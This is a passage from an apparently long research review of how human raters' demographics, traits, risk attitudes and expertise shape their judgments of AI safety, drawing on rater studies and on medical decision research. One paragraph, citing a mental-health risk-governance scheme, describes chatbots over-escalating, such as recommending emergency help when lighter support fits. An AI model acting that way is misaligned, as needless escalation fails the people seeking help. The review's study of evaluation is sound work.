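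Some groups also reacted more strongly to serious harm. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would flag a conversation rose from 20% when experts considered it benign to 53% when they considered it extreme, while for White raters it rose by only 11 points. If the experts are right about which conversations are harmful, this is closer to a difference in sensitivity than in strictness. The estimates for Indigenous raters are based on just ten people.

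Demographics left most of the differences between individuals unexplained. Homan and colleagues estimate that demographics and the phase of data collection together explain 28% to 30% of the variance on the underlying scale, but the phase partly reflects which conversations people saw. Adding demographics to the model barely changed the spread between individual raters, which was 2.33 on the paper's scale without them, 2.46 with them, and 2.25 with combinations of them. If raters differed mainly because they belonged to different groups, this spread should have shrunk a lot.

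Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, reached a similar result with a simpler method. They measured how well the members of a group agree with each other, measured how well they agree with everyone else, and divided the first figure by the second. A ratio of 1 means that knowing someone's group tells you nothing about whom they will agree with. To see which ratios could arise by chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic labels among the raters. These are some of their results for the 350 conversations:

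| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Black raters | 0.19 | 0.18 | 1.06 |
| White women | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

Only the ratio for White men remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute White men's cohesion to a strong preference for "safe", which the men chose almost three times as often as "unsafe". White women and Asian women each agreed more with people outside their group than with people in it. All of the agreement figures are low. The highest was 0.24, for Latine women, so even two of them would often disagree.

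Gaps between groups are also modest for AI-generated images. *Whose View of Safety?* collected ratings from 637 people and found that the probability of a Black rater scoring an image as more harmful to themselves than a White rater did was about 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. For a woman compared with a man, it was 0.55. An earlier report on the same study, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 4 of 1.20 for Black raters and 0.77 for White raters, and 1.08 for women and 0.85 for men.

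When the question was about harm to others, the probabilities fell to 0.53 for ethnicity and 0.52 for gender, so the change of wording removed more than half of each gap. Age made almost no difference to either question (the probability was 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest), although it was one of the clearest predictors in the chatbot data.

### How groups use a severity scale

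Two groups with the same average score may mean different things by a score of 3. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, tested this on the image ratings. They took the images a group had given each score and calculated the share that a reference panel had called unsafe. If higher scores signal more serious violations, this share should rise with each step up the scale. They also measured how well a group's scores separated the panel's unsafe images from its safe ones.

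With policy-trained raters as the reference panel, East Asian and Latinx groups did worst on the first measure but about as well as other groups on the second. They could separate unsafe images from safe ones, but the finer steps in their ratings were less informative. Among East Asian raters, for example, a score of 3 did not consistently indicate a more serious violation than a score of 1.

Mishra and colleagues then used the rest of the crowd as the reference panel for each group. This time, Black groups did worst on both measures. The ratings were the same, so the choice of panel must explain the change. A group that disagrees with the majority about what is serious will look unresponsive whenever the majority sets the standard. Researchers can't treat these measures as tests of a rater's skill until they decide whose view of severity is right.

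### PluriHarms: traits and harm scores

The most direct evidence on psychological traits comes from PluriHarms, the dataset in which some people gave contradictory scores to nearly identical prompts. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) started with 5,692 prompts from a safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to clearly harmful. They selected 150 of these, mostly from the middle of the range, where they expected people to disagree. A hundred raters in the United States each scored all 150 prompts, giving 15,000 ratings.

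The raters had to imagine that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer. They scored the potential harm from 0 (e.g. a question about the weather) to 100 (e.g. a request for help with trafficking children). For scores in between, they used their own values and judgment. They never saw an answer, so the study can't show how traits affect judgments of a vague reply, a partial refusal or a wrong answer.

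Li and colleagues recorded ten background characteristics: age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, politics, religion, sexual orientation, social media use and experience of toxic behaviour online. Questionnaires gave another 21 scores. Ten covered guiding values such as power, tradition and benevolence, and five covered moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Four measured aspects of empathy, one measured intellect and imagination, and one measured familiarity with AI.

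Many of these scores overlapped, so the researchers condensed them into three factors. The first contrasts power and authority with concern for other people in general. The second combines empathy, imagination, familiarity with AI, and concern about harm and fairness. The third contrasts tradition and purity with pleasure and excitement.

These measures leave large gaps on temperament. Of the Big Five traits, the study covered only parts of openness (intellect and imagination), and it did not measure risk tolerance. The closest measure to anxiety was an empathy scale for personal distress, on which people rate how upset they become in emergencies and other tense situations. The study combined that scale with the other measures into the three factors, so its own relationship to harm scores is unknown.

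The researchers then tested how well different sets of predictors explained the scores:

| Predictors | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |
| Rater traits | 2.3% |
| Rater traits and their combinations | 6.9% |
| Prompt features, rater traits and combinations of the two | About 30% |

The content of the prompt mattered far more than who the rater was. Prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime received higher scores than those involving psychological or social harm.

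Among the background characteristics, more experience of online toxicity and more frequent social media use most strongly predicted higher harm scores. Men, liberals and more educated raters gave lower scores. Ethnicity, religion, income and sexual orientation had no significant effect on their own.

Political differences were larger among people with more experience of online toxicity, and education strengthened the effect of the second factor, which includes empathy. People who favoured power and authority responded more strongly to sexual content and less strongly to harm to children. These effects were tiny, with the largest coefficient at 0.036 standard deviations, or about one point if scores have a standard deviation of 30.

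Raters were more predictable than their traits suggest. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a hundred of one person's scores and asked it to predict that person's other fifty. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with about 25 when it saw the average scores of all raters instead. People therefore have consistent scoring habits, whether or not a questionnaire can measure them. However, each person did all their ratings in one session, so some of these habits may not last beyond it.

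### Attitudes and personality in hate speech studies

Researchers have studied raters' attitudes for longer in hate speech, where the material is usually social media posts. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had 641 people rate 15 posts, and 173 people rate about 600 posts. According to the summary in *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), more conservative raters found anti-Black posts less toxic than other raters did, but posts in African American English more toxic.

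A general tendency to flag can't explain this reversal, because a strict rater would score both kinds of post higher. Sap and colleagues also measured empathy and altruism, which are closer to temperament than political beliefs are, but a trait that made people more protective in general couldn't explain the reversal either. The raters seem to have disagreed about which posts were offensive, rather than about how much offence to tolerate.

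Other findings also differ between studies. Liberals gave lower harm scores in PluriHarms, but in research on anti-Black posts, conservatives gave lower scores. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher scores in PluriHarms. But Homan and colleagues cite a study of 17,280 raters by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in which people who often saw others targeted by toxic content were less likely to call posts toxic. Mishra and colleagues note that even mildly religious people in that study tended to give higher toxicity scores. In PluriHarms, religion had no significant effect of its own. The studies used different questions and material, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other, but they make it hard to describe any of these groups as strict in general.

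In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2022) developed a questionnaire about how people arrive at hate speech labels and tried it on 170 annotators. The annotators' answers varied with age and personality and were related to the labels they chose.

Hettiachchi and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, had 109 people label tweets for sexism and misogyny. Politics, moral integrity, personality and sexist attitudes all helped predict how accurate people were and how readily they applied the hate speech label. The result for sexist attitudes is the least surprising, since the task was to recognise sexism. The personality result needs more caution because, with 109 people, a correlation must reach about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level. A study this size will miss most small effects and exaggerate those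 it detects.

*PersonaHate* (2025), another hate speech study, used Myers-Briggs types, which are a weak basis for conclusions about personality. The test puts people in one of two categories on each of four scales. Most people score near the middle, so a few different answers on a retest can change their type. The test also has no scale for neuroticism, the Big Five trait most closely related to anxiety. A study that uses it could therefore miss the trait that seems most likely to make an evaluator strict.

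*P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026), a larger study, did measure all of the Big Five. It collected 28,775 annotations from 543 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Raters labelled comments from Instagram, YouTube and Reddit by the social meanings they expressed, such as support, conflict or the sharing of knowledge. More open people used the "knowledge" label more often, and more conscientious people used "support" more often, but all the correlations were small. The platform a comment came from had the strongest effect on the labels.

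Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that personality significantly predicts the labels, but elsewhere they call the correlations exploratory, which fits their results better. None of the labels was about harm, so the results don't show whether someone who sees more support in a comment is more or less likely to call a chatbot's reply dangerous.

The larger hate speech datasets also provide little evidence for simple effects of rater type. Maurer and colleagues reanalysed several of them with a separate baseline for each rater. In two datasets, one with 262 raters and the other with 1,385, no rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own. An earlier analysis of the smaller dataset had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues suggest this may be because it didn't include rater baselines.

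Some combinations of rater characteristics and content still had an effect. For example, hateful words raised the scores of older raters more than those of younger ones. The statistical method is designed to shrink small, uncertain effects towards zero, so these results don't rule out weak effects of rater characteristics. They suggest that researchers should study which raters react to which content, instead of looking for people who flag everything.

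### What carries over to AI outputs

The results from social media probably apply fairly directly to hate speech produced by an AI system. Rating a racist joke is much the same task whether a person or a model wrote it. Raters' racial attitudes are therefore likely to affect the labels in a safety dataset that contains such jokes.

These attitudes are less likely to affect judgments of malware or dosage advice. Other attitudes may affect those judgments, such as how freely people think information should circulate, but these studies didn't test that. PluriHarms covers a wider range of content, including fraud, privacy and self-harm, and its prompts are requests to an AI assistant, so it is a better guide to the typical size of trait effects in AI safety than any study of offensive posts.

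The PluriHarms raters had no written policy. Trait effects should be smaller among professional raters who have one, except where the policy is vague. All of these studies concern raters, so their results may not extend to red-teamers or auditors.

### When a small effect matters

An effect that explains 2% of the variance can still change verdicts. Suppose raters score outputs from 0 to 100, and a developer counts any score above a cut-off as a flag. The scores for each output form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 points. Now replace the raters with otherwise identical people who score everything 5 points higher.

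| Original average score for the output | Flagged by the original raters | Flagged by the stricter raters |
|---|---|---|
| At the cut-off | 50% | 57% |
| 15 points below | 31% | 37% |
| 30 points below | 16% | 20% |
| 60 points below | 2% | 3% |

For an output at the cut-off, the shift is a sixth of a standard deviation, and about 57% of a bell curve lies above a point a sixth of a standard deviation below its centre. The effect would be hard to detect in a benchmark of blatantly dangerous requests, because few items would be near the cut-off.

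Five points is also a realistic size for a difference based on traits. If the scores in PluriHarms have a standard deviation of 30, traits that explain 2.3% of the variance produce predicted scores with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points (30 times the square root of 0.023). A rater whose traits put them one standard deviation above average would flag a borderline output about 56% of the time, and a rater one below average about 44%.

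Adding raters doesn't correct for a trait they all share. If each rater has a 57% chance of flagging a borderline output and they judge independently, a majority of five will flag it about 62% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 91% of the time. A larger panel averages out individual noise, but it also makes a slight shared leaning more likely to decide the verdict. On a panel split evenly between people who lean each way, the leanings largely cancel out.

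### Reasons for doubt

The trait effects in PluriHarms may be smaller than they look. When Li and colleagues tested the traits, they gave a separate baseline to each prompt but not to each rater. They therefore counted one person's 150 scores as if they came from 150 people with the same traits, which makes weak effects look statistically significant.

With 100 people, some of the apparent effect will also be due to chance. Thirteen traits unrelated to strictness would still seem to explain about 13% of the differences in strictness among that many people. If strictness accounts for 15% of the total variance, which is only a guess, that is about 2% of the total, close to the 2.3% that the traits explained.

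The 6.9% figure for combinations raises the same concern. Thirteen traits can form 78 pairs, so the researchers chose 24 predictors from as many as 91. Their selection method penalises extra predictors, but the penalty is too weak if it treats 15,000 ratings as independent. Testing the model on new raters would show how much of the 6.9% is real.

Other problems could make effects look smaller than they are. Short questionnaires measure personality imprecisely, which weakens correlations. P1SCO used ten questions to measure five traits. If 60% of the variation in a trait score reflects the trait itself, a true correlation of 0.20 will appear as about 0.15.

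Researchers may also exclude the raters who are most useful for studying these differences. Before analysing the chatbot ratings, Homan and colleagues looked for raters who disagreed with others unusually often, checked their response patterns by hand and excluded 31 who seemed unreliable. This protects the data from careless work, but an unusually anxious or relaxed rater could look careless too. If some of those excluded had sincere but extreme thresholds for calling an output unsafe, the remaining data understate how much raters differ.

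The order of tasks in PluriHarms may also have made the link between values and harm scores stronger than it would be in ordinary rating work. Raters answered questions about their own morals and values, took a two-minute break and then began scoring harm. Someone who had just said that preventing harm matters greatly may have tried to give scores consistent with that answer.

Even when a trait correlates with safety judgments, a related trait may explain the correlation. In PluriHarms, conservatives were more religious (a correlation of 0.45), and gender and politics were also related. The factor that includes empathy also includes familiarity with AI, so if people high on that factor give different ratings, it may be because they care more about others or because they know more about what a chatbot can do.

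Experience of online toxicity was one of the strongest predictors of higher scores, but it is even harder to interpret. People reported this experience themselves, so their answers depended on what they counted as toxic. Someone with a low threshold will remember more toxic encounters than someone else who has read the same posts. The question may therefore have measured strictness again rather than a cause of it. Records of what people actually saw online would help separate exposure from interpretation.

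## Do risk-averse people flag more?

Risk attitude is the disposition most closely tied to the threshold rule, because people who avoid risks in their own lives may also weigh misses heavily and so flag more. But a search found no studies that gave AI safety raters a validated measure of risk tolerance and compared it with their labels. The search did not target red-teamers or auditors by name. The evidence therefore comes from other professions, mostly medical ones.

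The closest evidence involving AI measures people's opinions of AI development rather than how they label outputs. *Support for AI Development* (2024) asked respondents to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and to say how strongly they supported further development of AI. Each extra point of willingness to take risks was associated with 0.203 points more support (95% confidence interval 0.189 to 0.218). This doesn't show that risk-takers would flag fewer outputs. They may support AI because they expect more benefits from it, and someone who strongly supports AI could still judge individual outputs strictly, for instance because they worry that scandals would set the technology back.

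### Three ways to measure risk attitude

Psychologists mostly measure risk attitude by asking people to describe themselves. The General Risk Propensity Scale (GRiPS) of Zhang, Highhouse and Nye (2018) has eight statements, such as "I commonly make risky decisions", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Development and validation of the General Risk Propensity Scale (GRiPS)* reports that, among 1,523 people, the scale helped predict outcomes at work, in education and in life generally, even after accounting for the Big Five personality traits.

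Other scales measure risk-taking separately in different areas of life. The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT, covers ethical, financial, health and safety, recreational, and social risks. Blais and Weber introduced a shorter version in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* (2006). According to UBC Sauder's *Domain Specific Risk Attitude (DoSpeRT)*, people rate each of its 30 activities twice, for how likely they would be to do it and how risky it seems. This helps separate how dangerous people think an activity is from how much danger they will accept.

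To measure risk attitude, economists tend to prefer choices with money at stake. In a lottery task, people choose between a safe payment and a gamble. In a balloon task, people earn money with each pump of a simulated balloon but lose those earnings if it bursts. Researchers can also count risky habits, for example by asking how many cigarettes someone smokes a day.

### How well the measures agree

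These methods give different results for the same people. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled data on 358 risk measures from 579,114 respondents in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. In the table, reliability is the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

| Type of measure | Reliability | Average correlation with other measures of the same type |
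|---|---|---|
| Self-described willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency of risky habits | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Gambles and similar tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Measures of different types had average correlations of only about 0.1 or less, so how boldly someone gambles in a laboratory is a poor guide to how they describe themselves. Random error doesn't seem to be the main reason. Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Whether both measures covered the same area of life explained about 11%.

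Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk preference to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. Self-descriptions and behavioural tasks had an average correlation of 0.06, and even the behavioural tasks correlated with each other at only 0.08. The researchers still found a general factor of risk preference across the self-descriptions and reported habits. This factor was very stable. When 109 people retook the tests six months later, their new scores on it correlated with their original ones at 0.85.

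This general factor accounted for about 19% of the variation in all the measures, and factors specific to areas such as health, money and traffic accounted for another 12%. Gambles barely measured the general factor. Frey and colleagues also compared the factor with Big Five scores for 297 of the participants. More open and extraverted people were somewhat more willing to take risks, and more conscientious and agreeable people somewhat less. They did not link neuroticism to the general factor, so an anxious evaluator isn't necessarily risk-averse.

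People's attitudes to risk can differ even between closely related areas. *DOSPERT+M*, a survey of medical risk attitudes in the United States, found that these attitudes correlated poorly with the health and safety part of DOSPERT. If people's attitudes to medical risks don't match their attitudes to other health risks, neither is a safe guide to how they will judge the risk a chatbot poses to a stranger.

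Research on toxicity labels also suggests that specific attitudes matter more than general ones. When Maurer and colleagues split their data in three ways, only two rater characteristics predicted the labels every time: whether the rater was fine with seeing that particular post, and whether they thought someone should remove it. General attitudes and moral values predicted the labels less consistently. But this is weaker support than it seems, because asking whether a post should be removed is close to asking for the label again.

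Unreliable risk measures make real effects harder to detect, as short personality questionnaires do. Suppose the true correlation between risk aversion and strictness is 0.20, and researchers can measure strictness perfectly. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level, they would need about 320 raters with a typical self-report scale or 780 with a typical gambling task. Li and colleagues had 100 raters for PluriHarms, so adding a risk questionnaire to a study of that size would probably not establish whether risk-averse raters are stricter.

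### Risk tolerance in the emergency department

Smulowitz, Burke and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in another profession, in *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department*. They linked survey responses from 691 emergency clinicians in Massachusetts, about 90% of them doctors, to insurance claims for 392,676 visits the clinicians handled from October 2015 to December 2017. At each visit, the clinician had to decide whether to admit the patient or send them home. Admission costs money and can expose the patient to infections and medical errors, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

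Clinicians see different patients, so comparing their raw admission rates would be misleading. Smulowitz and colleagues used each patient's age, sex, diagnosis and general health, along with the hospital and date, to predict each clinician's admission rate. They then calculated how far the actual rate was above or below the prediction, and tested whether this difference correlated with the clinician's scores on four questionnaires.

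| Questionnaire | Correlation with admitting more than projected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | −0.09 | −0.16 to −0.02 |
| Need for definite answers | −0.05 | −0.12 to 0.03 |
| Stress from uncertainty | −0.06 | −0.13 to 0.02 |
| Fear of malpractice suits | 0.003 | −0.08 to 0.07 |

More risk-tolerant clinicians admitted slightly fewer patients than projected, as the threshold rule would suggest. But the correlation was only −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation between clinicians. The middle half of clinicians admitted between 36% and 48% of their patients, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 9 percentage points. Even if none of that spread came from differences between their patients, a clinician one standard deviation more risk-tolerant than average would send home less than one extra patient per hundred.

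The association might also be due to chance. Its *p*-value was 0.04, which would not be significant after correcting for testing four questionnaires. The other three showed no significant association. If anything, clinicians who found uncertainty more stressful admitted slightly fewer patients, whereas one might expect anxious people to admit more.

The study may have missed part of the effect. Clinicians completed the survey three to five years after the visits, and some may have given the answers they thought their colleagues would approve of. Smulowitz and colleagues also suggest that risk-averse clinicians may order more tests. If a blood test and a scan rule out a heart problem, even a very cautious doctor can send the patient home, and the admission rate would not reflect that caution.

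The risk tolerance questionnaire also measured general attitudes to risk, not attitudes to medical decisions. The Pearson risk scale, a similar six-item questionnaire printed in *Chest pain out-of-hours*, doesn't mention patients, even though its developers designed it for decisions about patients with chest pain. It asks whether people enjoy taking risks and value security.

### Is a person's threshold stable?

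Clinicians don't seem to have one threshold for everything. Smulowitz and colleagues ranked clinicians by how often they admitted patients, separately for five common conditions, and found that the rankings were mostly weakly correlated. The intraclass correlation was 0.48 between heart complaints and fainting, 0.09 between urinary problems and fainting, and between 0.14 and 0.30 for most other pairs.

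Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. The average clinician saw only about 23 patients who had fainted, so chance alone would make their admission rates vary by about 10 percentage points. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found more consistent habits among doctors treating older patients, though it used a different statistical method. Still, the results give little reason to think that an evaluator who is strict about medical advice will be equally strict about malware or sexual content. A researcher could test this by having the same raters judge several kinds of harm, with enough items of each kind to estimate each rater's threshold for it.

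### Radiologists and construction workers

Evidence from radiology better supports the idea that temperament matters. Carney, Yi and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Reactions to Uncertainty and the Accuracy of Diagnostic Mammography* that radiologists less comfortable with uncertainty were more likely to recall patients. This seems to conflict with the Massachusetts results, where stress from uncertainty had no clear association with admissions.

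However, recalling a patient is a way to get more information, whereas an emergency doctor can order tests without admitting anyone. Discomfort with uncertainty may lead people to investigate further instead of treating a case as dangerous. A study of AI evaluators would therefore need to measure how often they ask for more context or a second opinion, as well as how often they flag.

*Re-Thinking the Mediating Role of Emotional Valence and Arousal* (Wang and Liao, 2021) used a task much closer to rating AI outputs. Seventy male construction workers in Beijing each judged 120 photographs of building sites as "safe" or "dangerous". They also said how acceptable they found eight situations on a building site, such as a crane lifting more than its limit. These questions matched the task better than questions about rock climbing would.

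Wang and Liao did not report whether risk-tolerant workers said "dangerous" less often. They measured how long workers looked at the relevant part of each photograph and whether their answers were correct. They also reported the effect on attention inconsistently. In the abstract, risk tolerance had no significant direct effect on attention, but in the results section it increased attention. Because each hazard appeared in one safe and one dangerous photograph, a researcher could still use the original data to calculate each worker's sensitivity and threshold for saying "dangerous", then compare both with risk tolerance.

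### What a mistake costs the decision-maker

People may also weigh a miss heavily because of the consequences they would face. Quinn, Chung and Kim (2023), in *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain*, analysed about 1.16 million US emergency visits by patients whose chest pain was probably not serious. Doctors admitted 16.6% of these patients. For each additional successful malpractice claim per 100,000 residents in a state, the admission rate was 3.7 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 5.3). The researchers found no clear association for heart attacks, where doctors have little discretion.

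We would expect this pattern if legal risk lowered doctors' thresholds, since only borderline decisions would change. Quinn and colleagues compared each state with itself over time, so lasting differences between states can't explain the result. But claims and admissions both fell over the decade, and the researchers link the fall in admissions to better tools for identifying low-risk patients. They don't mention adjusting for the year when they describe their statistical model, so a shared trend may account for part of the association. The comparison with heart attacks doesn't rule this out, because those tools would not affect heart attack admissions.

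Quinn and colleagues also cite a survey of doctors who were admitting patients to rule out a serious heart problem. The doctors said they would not have admitted 29% of these patients if the legal system had accepted that some misses were unavoidable. Under the threshold rule, allowing no misses means setting the threshold at zero.

Legal pressure could affect admissions even though fear of malpractice did not predict them in Massachusetts. Clinicians in one state work under the same laws, and pressure that makes them all equally cautious would not create differences between them.

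*Concerns about medical malpractice suits may lead to more diagnostic mammograms* summarises a 2005 survey by Elmore, Taplin and colleagues, in which 58.5% of 124 radiologists said that concern about lawsuits had moderately or greatly increased how often they recommended biopsies. The researchers also expected radiologists' recall rates to be associated with their personal experience of malpractice claims, but did not find this. In *Part II*, an interview on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, D'Orsi, one of the researchers, suggested that nearly all radiologists were reading defensively, whether or not anyone had sued them. That is plausible, but a study that compares radiologists under the same pressure can't test it.

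Radiologists also greatly overestimate their risk of being sued. In 2002, they put their chance of a lawsuit in the next five years at 41%, although only 8% reported a claim in the previous five, according to DOTmed's *Radiologists Overestimate Their Overall Risk of Malpractice Lawsuits in Breast Imaging*. A radiologist who recalls many patients for this reason may have an ordinary attitude to risk but a mistaken belief about how likely a lawsuit is. Accurate information could change that radiologist's threshold for recalling patients without changing their temperament.

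Concern for patients may matter more than concern about lawsuits. In *Perspectives of Emergency Clinicians About Medical Errors Resulting in Patient Harm*, Ostrovsky, Novack and colleagues (2022) asked emergency clinicians to rate, from 1 to 6, how much they agreed that they feared making a mistake that would harm a patient, and one that would lead to a lawsuit. The average was 4.40 for harm and 3.40 for lawsuits. The two fears correlated at 0.53, so a measure of lawsuit fear alone will also capture some concern for patients. More experienced clinicians reported less of both fears, which suggests these are not simply fixed traits, although the most fearful people may also leave the profession. Ostrovsky and colleagues did not test whether either fear affected clinicians' decisions.

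### What carries over to AI

People who rate AI outputs and emergency doctors both make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, and in both jobs a miss has different consequences from a false alarm. If risk tolerance generally affects how people weigh those consequences, it should affect decisions in both jobs, mainly in borderline cases.

The effect would be small if the Massachusetts correlation applied unchanged. A rater one standard deviation more risk-averse than average would be 0.09 standard deviations stricter. In Ford and colleagues' data, that would raise the chance of calling a borderline response harmful from 50% to about 51%, or to 52% at the upper end of the confidence interval. For a rater one standard deviation stricter than average, the chance is 65%.

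The true effect for AI raters could be larger, because they get less feedback. A doctor may hear that a patient they sent home has returned with a heart attack, and may learn from many such cases which patients to keep in hospital. A rater seldom finds out whether an answer they passed hurt anyone, so they may rely more on their own disposition.

Raters are unlikely to be sued over a harmful answer, but they may lose work if their labels look unreliable. Homan and colleagues excluded raters partly for disagreeing with others unusually often. A risk-averse rater who knows about such checks has a reason to give the answer they expect from the majority instead of their own, which would hide differences in temperament.

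Written policies should make differences in evaluators' risk attitudes even harder to detect. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several cultures and languages, required annotators to consult written standards whenever a case was borderline.

An organisation can also control how often people flag. Breast screening programmes, for example, often set target recall rates. Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues studied the effect of different targets by having five radiologists read the same 200 cases, 20 of them abnormal (*Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, 2019). If an AI developer told raters to flag the worst 10% of outputs, risk attitude could affect which outputs they chose but not how many.

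Hiring may make raters more alike in temperament. DesiCrew, a company that worked on Pluralis, interviews candidates to check that they are resilient enough for disturbing content. This protects workers, but it may also select calmer people. If so, a study of these raters would underestimate the effect of temperament in the general population. Their shared calmness could still affect the labels, but comparing the raters only with each other would not reveal it.

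### Why a cautious person might flag less

Risk-averse raters flag more only if flagging seems the safer choice to them. Someone who worries about getting into trouble for false accusations, or about blocking information that a person urgently needs, may see passing an output as safer. Two equally risk-averse raters could therefore lean in opposite directions because they fear different mistakes, and they would still get the same score on a risk-tolerance questionnaire.

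A narrow definition of harm can have a similar effect. The Pluralis annotators had to decide whether a response encouraged or enabled material harm, illegal acts or physical danger. A cautious rater might find a response disturbing but pass it because it doesn't clearly fit the definition. Annotators could also choose "Unsure", which let them avoid both wrongly flagging a response and wrongly passing it. If a developer drops the "Unsure" answers before calculating each rater's flagging rate, some of the most cautious raters may look average or even lenient.

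An AI system can itself be too cautious. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a rating scheme that treats both over-escalation and failing to respond to a real risk as errors. A chatbot over-escalates when, for example, it recommends emergency help although something less intensive would be more appropriate. An evaluator who mainly fears a missed suicide risk may accept that recommendation, while one who worries about frightening people away from support may mark it as a mistake. A count of flagged responses would make the first evaluator look lenient, although both were trying to prevent harm.

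## Do trained experts agree more?

Doctors differ in how readily they admit patients, but they know far more medicine than most people who label AI outputs. That knowledge could make experts agree more, because they can better predict what would hurt someone. But years of practice could also leave each expert with firm standards that colleagues don't share. The evidence comes from reliability studies and interviews in which researchers did not measure the experts' personality or risk tolerance, so it bears on temperament only indirectly.

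### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to messages about mental health problems. The researchers wrote the messages, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. For example, a heavy drinker might hint at a changed evening routine or say outright that the hangovers were getting worse. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 messages.

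The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, scoring practice responses and discussing where they differed. Each then rated every response alone, without knowing which model had written it. They used eight scales, each running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The "boundaries" scale measured how clearly the chatbot explained its own limits and when the person needed professional help.

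| Scale | Average, Psychiatrist A | Average, Psychiatrist B | Average, Psychiatrist C | ICC (one rater) | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
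| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Agreement was poor on every scale, and much of the disagreement was in the same direction. Psychiatrist A scored higher than Psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons, lower in 15% and the same in 33%. If they had applied the same standard and made only occasional mistakes, each would have scored higher than the other about equally often.

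### The safety-first expert gave the highest scores

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist about how they had judged the responses. Psychiatrist A put safety first and began by asking "could this hurt someone?", yet gave the highest scores, averaging 4.19 across the eight scales. A generally passed responses that avoided active harm, even if they did little else for the person.

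Psychiatrist B, who averaged 3.76, cared most about whether someone would go on to seek help. B thought a safe answer could still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. Psychiatrist C, who averaged 3.64, stressed culture and context, and thought advice suited to one community could be wrong for another.

Stronger professed caution therefore did not mean stricter scoring. An evaluator who cares mainly about avoiding harm has fewer reasons to mark a response down than one who also expects warmth, cultural awareness and a disclaimer. An organisation that tried to build a strict panel by choosing people who said most strongly that they put safety first might have picked the most generous scorer of the three.

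C wasn't strict about everything either, although the paper is confusing on this point. In their results, Jafari and colleagues interpret high scores on the two harm scales as more harm, and conclude that C found the responses more dangerous and less helpful. But in their appendix's rubric, which the psychiatrists could see while rating, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm and a 1 means death or irreversible harm is likely.

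The scores also fit the rubric's direction better than the reverse. All three psychiatrists averaged about 4 or more on both harm scales. If high scores meant more harm, they would have judged the typical answer from a mainstream chatbot to be close to lethal. If they followed the rubric, C saw the least harm, B saw the most, and A was in between.

The 3.5-to-1 ratio combines quality and harm scores. On average, C was harsher than A about all six aspects of quality but more lenient about both aspects of harm, so many of the 15% of comparisons in which C scored higher probably came from the harm scales. A single strictness score for each psychiatrist would hide this difference. If a developer blocked responses according to the harm scores, B's scores would block the most responses and C's the fewest.

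Jafari and colleagues suggest that differences in clinical risk tolerance help explain the disagreement, especially about suicide. That is possible, but they didn't measure risk tolerance, and three people would be too few to test the idea. Risk tolerance explained very little about the Massachusetts emergency clinicians' admissions, so there is no strong reason to expect it to explain large gaps here. The researchers also say that the psychiatrists' existing views on whether AI should offer mental health support probably affected their ratings.

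### One expert gave nearly everything a 2

The largest gap was on boundaries. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), while A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. In the interview, C said a response could earn a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be providing therapy.

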